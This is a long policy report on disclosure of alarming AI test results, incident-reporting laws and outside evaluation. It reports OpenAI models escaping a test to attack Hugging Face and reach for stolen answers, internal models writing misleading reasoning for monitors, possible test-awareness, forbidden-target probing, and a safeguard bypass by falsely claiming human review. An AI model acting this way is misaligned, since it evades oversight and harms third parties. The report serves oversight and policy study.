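Meta staff continued to expect leaks. When the company began a study in 2023 that followed 4,000 American teenagers, one employee objected to its catchy acronym, MYST, because it would make the study sound more interesting "when/if it leaks". The plaintiffs say Meta has never disclosed that study's results either. Some people fear that companies would do less research if they were forced to disclose such findings.

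Showing results to independent experts in confidence would reduce the risk of bad headlines, but only if the company listens to them. Yuan (2026) reports in *Meta safety-expert panel a 'sham,' former advisor says in Tennessee trial* that a psychologist quit Meta's panel on self-harm and suicide because she thought the panel existed for "window shopping".

The federal case in which the Mercury documents emerged also includes claims by state attorneys general. In its *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to decide the states' claims in Meta's favour before trial. The court made no finding on any allegedly deceptive statement because neither side had identified the statements at issue, and it ordered the states to identify them before trial. In July, IBTimes UK noted that no trial had yet tested the claims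 about Mercury. The states' case was before the court in August, when Digital Journal's *Some of Meta's safety tools were 'designed to fail'* (2026) reported testimony about Meta's safety features. If the September 2020 slides become public, other researchers will be able to see how many people took part in the pilot and how much better they felt.

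## 2023 to 2026: how AI developers handle early signs of dangerous capability

Neither side in the Meta litigation has quoted a rule for judging the Mercury pilot's result that was written before the pilot. AI developers have published such rules for tests of their own models. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could carry out severe harm, or seriously help someone else do so, such as by launching a cyberattack or making a biological weapon. A capability threshold is the level at which the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, dates the first frontier AI safety policy to September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had one, and nine of them set capability thresholds.

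In 2023 developers usually published their findings in a system card, a document of test results released with the model. OpenAI published one with GPT-4 that March. Developers did not need to publish a card for a model they never released. They still publish system cards, but OpenAI has since announced one alarming result weeks before a release.

### How a test produces a result

A developer first describes how a model might cause severe harm and sets a threshold. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Developers cannot test this by asking novices to build weapons, so they use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work or biology tasks on a computer.

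The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, describes in *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) how Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sets up its tests. Anthropic may use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which it has not trained to refuse dangerous requests. It gives the model software tools and extra time to reason, then compares the scores with those of people and earlier models, and with two kinds of threshold. A score below the "rule-out" threshold suggests that the model lacks the dangerous ability, and a score above the "rule-in" threshold suggests that the model has it. People have to judge the many results that fall between the two.

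### Why an early result may be wrong

Developers often test a model before its training is complete, and the model may improve afterwards. Nine of the twelve policies that METR reviewed specify when or how often the developer will test, typically during training, before release and after release.

Testers may also fail to bring out everything a model can do. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes its evaluations as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because better prompts, further training, longer runs or different supporting software could produce abilities the tests missed. Seven of the twelve policies include a commitment to avoid such underestimates.

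Testers who give a model only a few attempts at a task can miss a rare success. Suppose a model has a 3 percent chance of completing a harmful task on each attempt. Testers who let it try 10 times would have a 74 percent chance of seeing only failures. A criminal who let it try 100 times would have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Even a model with a 25 percent success rate would fail all 10 attempts in about one test in 18.

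OpenAI calculates its margins of error by repeatedly resampling the model's attempts at each problem. It warns that this method can understate uncertainty when there are few problems or attempts. If a model fails a problem five times out of five, every resample also contains five failures, so the calculated margin of error is zero.

Scores can also be too high. A model with internet access may look up an answer instead of working it out, or it may have seen the test problems in training. Testers call both problems contamination.

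The newest difficulty is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. Testers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that some of the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write a misleading version for the people monitoring them. The article relies on unnamed sources and gives no figures for how often this happens. If the sources are right, a low score could mean that a model lacks an ability or that it has the ability but did not show it.

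All these problems except contamination tend to make a dangerous model look safe, so a reassuring early result deserves more suspicion than an alarming one.

### The "cannot rule out" rule

Some developers have responded by reversing the burden of proof. In 2025 Anthropic required stronger protections for any model that had reached a capability threshold or that it had not yet shown to be sufficiently far below one.

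Suppose a company decides that a model scoring below 50 on a virology test could not seriously help a novice. Its new model scores 40, but past experience suggests that better prompting could add up to 15 points. If the company had to add safeguards only after proof of danger, it could release the model as usual. Under the "cannot rule out" rule, it must add them or keep testing until it is confident that the model would stay below 50.

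This trigger is lower than any of those for chemicals or drugs. The Environmental Protection Agency looks for evidence that reliably ascribes an effect to a chemical, whereas here a lack of reassuring evidence is enough. But the rule only requires the company to protect its model and doesn't require it to tell anyone.

A low trigger makes sense when the precaution is easy to reverse. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if further tests showed the model was below the threshold. A drug company that withdraws a medicine by mistake will find the damage much harder to undo.

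An AI developer also decides for itself whether it has ruled out a dangerous capability. In notes published with its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed one threshold, but wrote that ruling this out confidently was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of the model carrying out sabotage. Outsiders could examine the argument in that report, but Anthropic had still made the decision itself.

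Companies can also rewrite their policies. METR counted eight policies that set conditions for halting development, including Anthropic's. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its condition so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

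Anthropic first applied its stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3, when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. The threshold was whether a model could significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had judged the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 to be far enough below this threshold not to need these protections, though that model had improved on some related tasks.

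Opus 4 did clearly better. Some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) states that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 needed the higher standard, but could not rule this out. The company added filters to block dangerous biological information and tightened its defences against theft of the model. Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved less, was not close enough to the threshold to raise the same concern.

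The filters blocked some legitimate questions and needed extra computing power. Anthropic also withheld details of the attacks it was most worried about, because publishing them might encourage someone to try them. The American Medical Association's ethics code allows researchers to withhold findings for a similar reason. But withholding the details also made it harder for outsiders to judge whether Anthropic was worried about the right threats.

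OpenAI made a similar decision on July 17, 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run programs for users. It rated the system High for biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune (2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the system without extensive safeguards. The safeguards included refusals and systems that sent suspicious requests to experts for review. *Risky Business*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear and biological risks, praised the decision as a model for other developers.

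In both cases the public learned of the uncertain finding when the product was released. OpenAI had given a more general public warning in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology.

OpenAI soon gave GPT-5 the same precautionary rating. In August 2026 it was also treating new versions of GPT-5.6 as High in biology and chemistry and in cybersecurity. When a precautionary rating becomes routine, the safeguards stay in place, which benefits users and everyone else. But even though a drug regulator would still want the follow-up study, the company has less reason to find out whether the suspicion was correct, because it has already accepted most of the burdens of a positive result.

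### Astra: 25 days from suspicion to confirmation

In early August 2026 OpenAI ran internal tests of GPT-6 Astra, a model it had not yet released. On the night of August 6 it concluded that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities". OpenAI's policy rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target when given only a general goal.

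OpenAI announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It took less than a day to tell the public, while a chemical maker has 30 days to report an early finding and the sponsor of a drug trial has 7 days to report even a fatal reaction.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that OpenAI gave the news to a journalist before making it generally available. The announcement said that OpenAI would work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model, but did not say whether it had already told them about the result. It also contained no test scores, so outsiders learned that OpenAI was worried but could not judge how strong its evidence was.

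An early public announcement was still reasonable. Nobody outside OpenAI could use Astra, so the news gave attackers little help. It also gave other companies some time to strengthen their defences. A mistaken announcement would mainly have embarrassed OpenAI.

The consequences inside the company were larger than in 2025. A High rating requires safeguards before release, but a Critical rating also requires them during development. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model that involved software tools. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used in the monitored work. As of August 18, many of the paused tasks had not resumed.

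OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. The delay cannot be attributed entirely to the Astra finding, because OpenAI was also responding to a real attack by its models on another company, Hugging Face.

Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of its ability to exploit known software flaws. OpenAI suspected contamination, so its follow-up tests included a new one built from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, and used two flaws that nobody had previously reported. In separate tests designed by experts, it also broke through the defences of a browser and an operating system.

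OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1, 25 days after the company's first announcement. OpenAI planned to release the model soon, but to limit access to its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first.

Changing the test problems was a good way to check the original result, but the published evidence is still limited. The threshold refers to "many" protected systems, but the expert tests OpenAI described covered a browser and an operating system. The company ran the follow-up itself and, in its announcement, attributed none of the results to a government agency or an outside safety organisation.

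An AI developer could also be biased towards overstating a danger, because it may gain from an alarming result as well as lose by it. A model that is dangerously good at finding software flaws is also valuable to anyone who wants to fix them, whereas asbestos companies gained nothing from evidence that their product caused tumours. Independent confirmation would help with bias in either direction.

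### Claude Mythos Preview and the order of telling

Four months before the Astra announcement, Anthropic faced a similar problem with Claude Mythos Preview. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. It had identified thousands of serious flaws, some decades old. When Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, it limited access to a consortium of launch partners.

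Limited access makes sense for this kind of finding because telling everyone at once would also tell attackers. If a model finds a flaw in a widely used browser, everyone who uses the browser is at risk, but only its maker can fix the flaw, so the maker needs to know first.

It is less clear whom Anthropic told first about the model itself. The company had been submitting models to the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation since 2024, so officials might have examined Mythos before April. The Next Web does not say whether they did, or whether the launch partners learned of the model before the government.

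European officials, who were not among the chosen partners, wanted access for their own cyber defence and objected to an American company having sole control of such a tool. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give access to more organisations.

After Mythos, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in agreeing to let the Commerce Department's centre test models before release. The centre had fewer than 200 staff and had completed more than 40 evaluations. The agreements were voluntary and the centre could not block a release, so a company with a worrying result could legally have released the model without submitting it.

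### When the test itself causes harm

A test can also harm people who never agreed to take part. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol took part, along with an unreleased model that OpenAI had not named and had since deactivated. The dates for that attack come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's later coverage, and those for Anthropic from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

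Australia announced the breach of its health portal in September, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Google's test took place in May, and confirmation came in September. In the table, "unknown" means these accounts do not establish the date.

| Incident (all 2026) | Event | Company learned of it | Notice to those affected | Notice to government | Publication |
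|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | Unknown; Hugging Face had found the attack by July 16 | Unknown | July 16 by Hugging Face; August 26 in OpenAI's technical report |
| OpenAI and the Australian Medicare portal | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September, by Australia |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | July 30 |
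| Google's test | May | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | September |

Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI realised that its models were probably responsible. A reporting period that started when the company learned of the event would have begun a week after the attack ended. OpenAI later explained that it had not monitored every test and training run in which models used tools. It now aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert was false.

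The Environmental Protection Agency treats a chemical company as knowing what a prudent company would know. A similar standard for AI tests would have made the lack of monitoring harder to excuse, though people could still have argued about what a prudent developer should have monitored in July.

Anthropic made its announcement three to four months after the earliest breach. That was quick if the company discovered an April breach in late July and published it within days, but slow if it knew in April and waited. The dates needed to tell which happened are missing. The same applies to the Google test, where the gap was about four months.

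The date of any notice to government is unknown in all four cases. A company may have told officials in confidence within hours, whether or not the law required it, and the public might not know. The Medicare portal breach affected the Australian government directly, but it is still uncertain whether the government learned of it from OpenAI or discovered it independently.

The Hugging Face attack also exposed a weakness in capability thresholds. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical, yet the model took part in a real attack. The danger also depended on whether the model would stay within the limits of its task, which a test of ability alone does not measure.

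OpenAI designed a follow-up test for that, giving models very difficult tasks and placing tempting but forbidden targets nearby. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to reach those targets in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging if Astra did not recognise that it was being tested, but otherwise it shows only that Astra behaves well when it suspects a test. OpenAI did not discuss that possibility in its announcement, though it promised further details in Astra's system card.

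### How much developers publish

The companies with the best-known safety policies are a small part of the industry. In October 2026 the research firm SemiAnalysis published a count of 857 models released by nine leading Chinese developers between 2021 and September 15, 2026. The Indian Express reports the main figures:

- 31 releases, or 3.6 percent, had a published safety result for that specific model.
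- 9 releases, or 1.1 percent, had one at or before launch.
- 813 releases had no safety disclosure that the researchers could find.

The remaining 13 presumably had disclosures too general to count. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that the researchers wanted a number or a substantive conclusion about matters such as harmful output, privacy or dangerous capabilities. A statement that a company had tested its model did not qualify.

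These figures cover only published results. Companies may have run tests and kept the results private, and DeepSeek, one of the nine, describes its own safety evaluations and risk management in general terms. The counting method lowers the percentage. If a company releases a model in ten sizes and publishes results for the largest, nine releases count as having none, even if the smaller versions are less capable. The total also includes 116 research models. SemiAnalysis itself warned against using the rates to rank companies by safety, because companies name and count versions differently.

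The lack of results at launch is harder to explain away. For 22 of the 31 releases with results, none were available at launch, when users were deciding whether to adopt the model. SemiAnalysis also found that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with published tests covering all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks.

The report gave no comparable figure for American companies, so it cannot show how large the difference is. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published results for some of their major models, but an equivalent count would have to include their smaller releases and updates. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) concluded that even the strongest companies lacked independent oversight and that the rest were far behind on basic transparency. It covered evidence up to November 8, 2025, before the announcements about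 Mythos and Astra.

### Models that stay inside the company

Release counts exclude unreleased models, which worry some employees most. In November 2026 Mills reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told her that some models had been difficult or impossible to control in tests. Some people wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

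Employees also feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

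IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the report named none of the employees and contained no direct response from executives to the charge about profits. The number of sources makes it unlikely that the concern came from one or two unhappy people, but it does not show what share of the staff agreed. Readers also cannot check the tests the sources described.

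The companies' conduct supports part of the account. OpenAI paused training in August because it needed better controls. On November 30, the leaders of both companies separately called for tighter rules on advanced AI. Grande (2026) reports that they cited their decisions to pause the testing and release of models that did not meet their safety standards. Those decisions show that the companies were willing to tolerate some delay, but not whether the remaining risks were acceptable.

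If companies publish test results only when they release a model, a model they consider too dangerous to release gets no system card. Employees may still use it, and it may escape from a test. The unnamed model in the Hugging Face attack had never been released, so the people whose systems it entered could not have learned of the danger from published test results.

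## 2025 and 2026: what the law requires AI developers to report

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful AI models to give the US government the results of their red-team tests. In these tests, people deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous. The order's reporting rules applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Illinois has since adopted the same threshold, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

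The order required developers to give the government any test result suggesting that a model could help someone make a weapon, even if no accident had occurred. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, which ended the federal duty.

Three states and the European Union now have laws that require AI developers to report incidents promptly. A developer with an alarming test result but no incident can often wait months before telling anyone.

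### Four sets of rules

California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York followed that December, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act.

Hochul also negotiated an amendment with lawmakers and signed it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the RAISE Act's entire text. Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

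The EU's AI Act requires developers of the largest general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply and sets exact deadlines. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for employees of AI companies, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that have signed the Code's safety chapter. Meta has not signed, so it must show that it complies with the Act by other adequate means.

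| Rules on incidents | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | August 2025; enforceable from August 2026 |
| Who must report | Developers that use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in the state | The same as California | Developers that use at least 10²⁵ operations to train a model deployed in the EU |
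| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Reasonable belief that one has occurred | Reasonable belief that one has occurred | Serious incident |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | European AI Office |
| What the public sees | Anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Anonymised annual summary from 2028 | Anonymised annual summary from 2029 | No routine publication of reports |
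| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The Illinois column is based on the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as engrossed, a stage before final passage. In all three states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, a developer has only 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

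Only a handful of models are large enough for the state laws to apply, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, though analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Crowell & Moring reads the laws as applying to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, wherever the developer is based.

The state penalties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trains a big enough model must also report incidents, but the penalty clauses do not cover it. The fines are also small relative to revenue. For a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.01 percent, while the EU maximum would be $300 million.

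### What a report contains and when it is due

A state incident report can be short. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute, lists four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) has the same list. A developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report, whereas a chemical maker must send the Environmental Protection Agency important new information within 30 days.

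The European Code requires more. A signatory has 2 days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of the resolution. Reports must explain the root cause and what the company has done about it.

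California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers a critical safety incident. A company still deciding whether an event qualifies could argue that it has not yet discovered one. An American drug sponsor can similarly delay its 15-day deadline by taking time to decide whether an injury is reportable.

New York's law leaves less room for that argument. Its 72-hour reporting deadline runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents this as an improvement on California's rule. New York requires less certainty that an incident has happened, but the duty to report still covers only incidents.

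### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

All three states define a critical safety incident in essentially the same words. It is any of these:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
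- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

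*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies this definition to the July 2026 attack, in which OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. The attack caused no physical injury and limited financial damage, so only the clause on deception, which has three conditions, could apply.

The reporting requirement applied only if the models had deceived OpenAI. They bypassed its restrictions and tried to complete the test with stolen answers, which could count as deception. But they may have been using every available means to solve the task, and the public did not know whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

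The behaviour also had to occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. The attack began during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed that test to measure hacking ability in a controlled environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably meets this condition.

Finally, the attack had to demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. They consider this the hardest condition to meet, because most improvements to a model make its actions more consequential and this attack was far from causing mass injury or a billion dollars in damage. They conclude that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report.

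The last part of their argument is open to dispute. The clause requires evidence of increased risk, not of great damage, so the limited loss should not decide the question. The statute's list of dangerous conduct includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading the developer's control, and OpenAI's models did both. They also escaped by exploiting a previously unreported software flaw. A state attorney general could reasonably argue that this conduct demonstrated a materially increased risk.

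Deception would be harder to prove, because breaking through a barrier is different from misleading the people who built it. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, before OpenAI published its technical report, so later evidence about whether the models concealed their actions could change this assessment.

Only California's law was in force at the time. OpenAI realised on July 20 that its models were probably responsible and said so publicly the next day. If the law applied, the company had until August 4 to report, so its voluntary announcement came two weeks before that deadline. A more secretive company could have used the same doubts about the definition to justify filing nothing.

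California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so outsiders cannot easily check whether OpenAI filed one. Officials may still share the reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. The first anonymised summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

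The European category for serious cybersecurity breaches may fit the attack better, since it requires neither deception nor catastrophic risk. But the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market. The unreleased model involved in the attack may therefore fall outside the Act.

### Test results that are not incidents

An alarming test result is not in itself a critical safety incident. If a model scores well on a test of biological weapons knowledge, nobody has been harmed and the developer has not lost control of the model. Even when a model deceives its developer during a test, the result is exempt if the testers designed the test to elicit deception.

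Without that exemption, a company that looked hard for deception would have to file more reports than one that did not look, and might test less as a result. But the exemption also keeps some of the best early evidence of deception out of the incident system.

Some test results could still qualify. Employees told the journalist Mills that certain unreleased models write misleading versions of their reasoning for the people monitoring them. If a model did this during an ordinary programming test, it would arguably be using deception to subvert monitoring. The company would then have to decide whether the behaviour demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk.

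Most other results reach the authorities through routine risk assessments, which the state laws treat separately from incidents. When a large developer deploys a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It can do this in a system card. The developer may remove details to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must generally explain why and keep the full text for five years.

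Deployment under California law includes giving a model to outside companies to use. Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners would therefore probably have required a published summary. Sending an unreleased model to outside testers does not require one, because the law excludes access given mainly for evaluation.

Large developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of models they have not released, usually every three months. In California the developer can choose another reasonable schedule by informing the state in writing, but in New York the state's office must agree to a change.

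If OpenAI's summaries were due at the end of June and September, the company could have waited 55 days, until September 30, to report the Astra result it obtained on August 6. By then, it had already announced that it had confirmed the finding.

Some results may not belong in the summary, because the duty covers only risks from internal use. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon may pose little danger while only the company's staff can use it. The company could reasonably leave that result out and publish it when it releases the model. If it never released the model, the state and the public might never learn of the result.

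The duty also depends on the company making an assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has reason to skip assessments, or do them less rigorously, if the law requires it to report the results but sets no minimum standard. California reduces this problem by requiring large developers to publish and comply with a safety framework that covers internal use, though developers still write their own frameworks.

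New York originally came closer to requiring early warnings. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes a version that gave developers 72 hours to report an event suggesting that a model could cause critical harm. One example was a model acting without a user's request. The Hugging Face attack would probably have counted as such an event, but it is less clear that a test score would have. The 2026 amendment replaced this trigger with California's definition.

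The European Code requires signatories to give the AI Office a report on a model's risks when they place the model on the market. None of the Code's four incident categories covers a test result alone. So neither the state laws' incident rules nor the Code's would have required OpenAI to report the Astra result immediately.

Illinois also requires an annual independent audit from 2028. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer and must receive unredacted copies of all the documents it reasonably needs. It reports on whether the developer has complied with the law, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. An audit could reveal that a company had ignored an alarming result, but perhaps not until a year after the test.

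### Employees who want to raise an alarm

California allows an employee to report more than the company has to report. Its special protection for whistleblowers covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They may also report violations of the AI law.

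An alarming test result could be enough if it indicates such a danger, because no incident is necessary. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to silence the employee. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. They must give an employee who files a report monthly updates on the investigation. They must share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with those accused in them. An employee whose manager dismisses a worrying result can therefore reach the board through this channel.

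This protection covers disclosures to officials and to people with authority inside the company, but not to journalists. It gives employees a right to report, whereas a toxicologist at a chemical company can have a personal duty to do so. Other California employees can report suspected violations of the law under a more general statute, but an alarming test result is not in itself a violation.

Illinois has similar rules. New York's final act omits whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Kodama and Chen explain that employees whose contracts come under EU law have had enforceable protection against retaliation for these reports since August 2026.

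### Securities, privacy and consumer law

Other laws that were not written with AI tests in mind may also require disclosure. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reviews the main ones in the United States.

Public companies, but not private ones, must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. This could cover a serious attack involving a listed developer's systems, but would not normally cover a test showing that a model could carry out such an attack.

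All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. If an escaped model copied medical records, for example, a company might have to notify the patients. The notice would cover their data and might include little about the model's abilities.

The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, including misleading safety claims. New York used a similar law against GlaxoSmithKline over paroxetine, and New Mexico used one against Meta. A developer risks a lawsuit if it advertises a model as unable to assist with cyberattacks while holding test results that show otherwise. The case is harder to make against a developer that has made no such claim.

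California's AI law specifically prohibits a developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same rule. An early test result can therefore limit what a company may say about a model before the company has any duty to disclose the result.

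### Federal proposals and voluntary testing

As of September 16, 2026, no federal law generally required AI developers to disclose alarming capabilities or dangerous behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill that would require companies to report behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Another proposal would let the commerce secretary ask companies for evidence that they were taking precautions against harm. Both were still proposals.

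A federal law or standard could eventually change the state duties. California and New York may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least substantially equivalent to their own. New York would still require a copy of each report.

The federal government has mainly relied on voluntary arrangements. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering mandatory reviews before release, according to SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026). Crowell & Moring describe an executive order that instead created a voluntary regime for frontier models and let the director of the National Security Agency set the computing-power threshold for covered models.

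The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also tests unreleased models under its voluntary agreements with five developers. SecureWorld reports that developers sometimes supply versions with weaker safeguards so that the centre can look for national security risks. Earlier testing with Anthropic showed that users could bypass the model's protections by claiming that a human had reviewed a request, and Anthropic fixed the weakness.

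That case shows that confidential testing can alert the government to a problem early and let the company fix it without first publishing details that attackers could use. But the centre has no permanent legal standing, and White House officials forced out one director after four days. SecureWorld describes agreements to provide access to models but mentions no duty to hand over the company's own test results. A developer could give the centre a model without mentioning the finding that most worried the developer's own staff, and the centre's testers would have to find the problem themselves.

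## September to December 2026: what outside evaluators may publish

An embedded evaluator is an outside organisation with continuing access inside an AI company to assess its models and practices. The evaluator's staff can read training records and question employees, so they may learn of a worrying result that tests of the model alone would miss. Their contract determines what they may tell anyone else. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators broad freedom, but the agreements OpenAI announced in November gave them less.

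### The contracts before September

Developers already used outside testers, and some contracts gave the developer a veto over publication. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts from several agreements. One excerpt required the tester to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, much like the clause Betty Dong signed in 1988. It also treated the tester's own results as confidential if they came from an unreleased model. Another excerpt made the contract's terms confidential, so the tester could not tell readers what it had agreed to.

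OpenAI said that it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and listed reports that testers had published after review. One less strict excerpt let researchers publish non-commercial work on a publicly released model without approval, and lifted confidentiality after two years for anything that was not a trade secret.

The nonprofit METR had more control over its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a study of several companies published in May 2026. METR first wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which non-public facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report itself.

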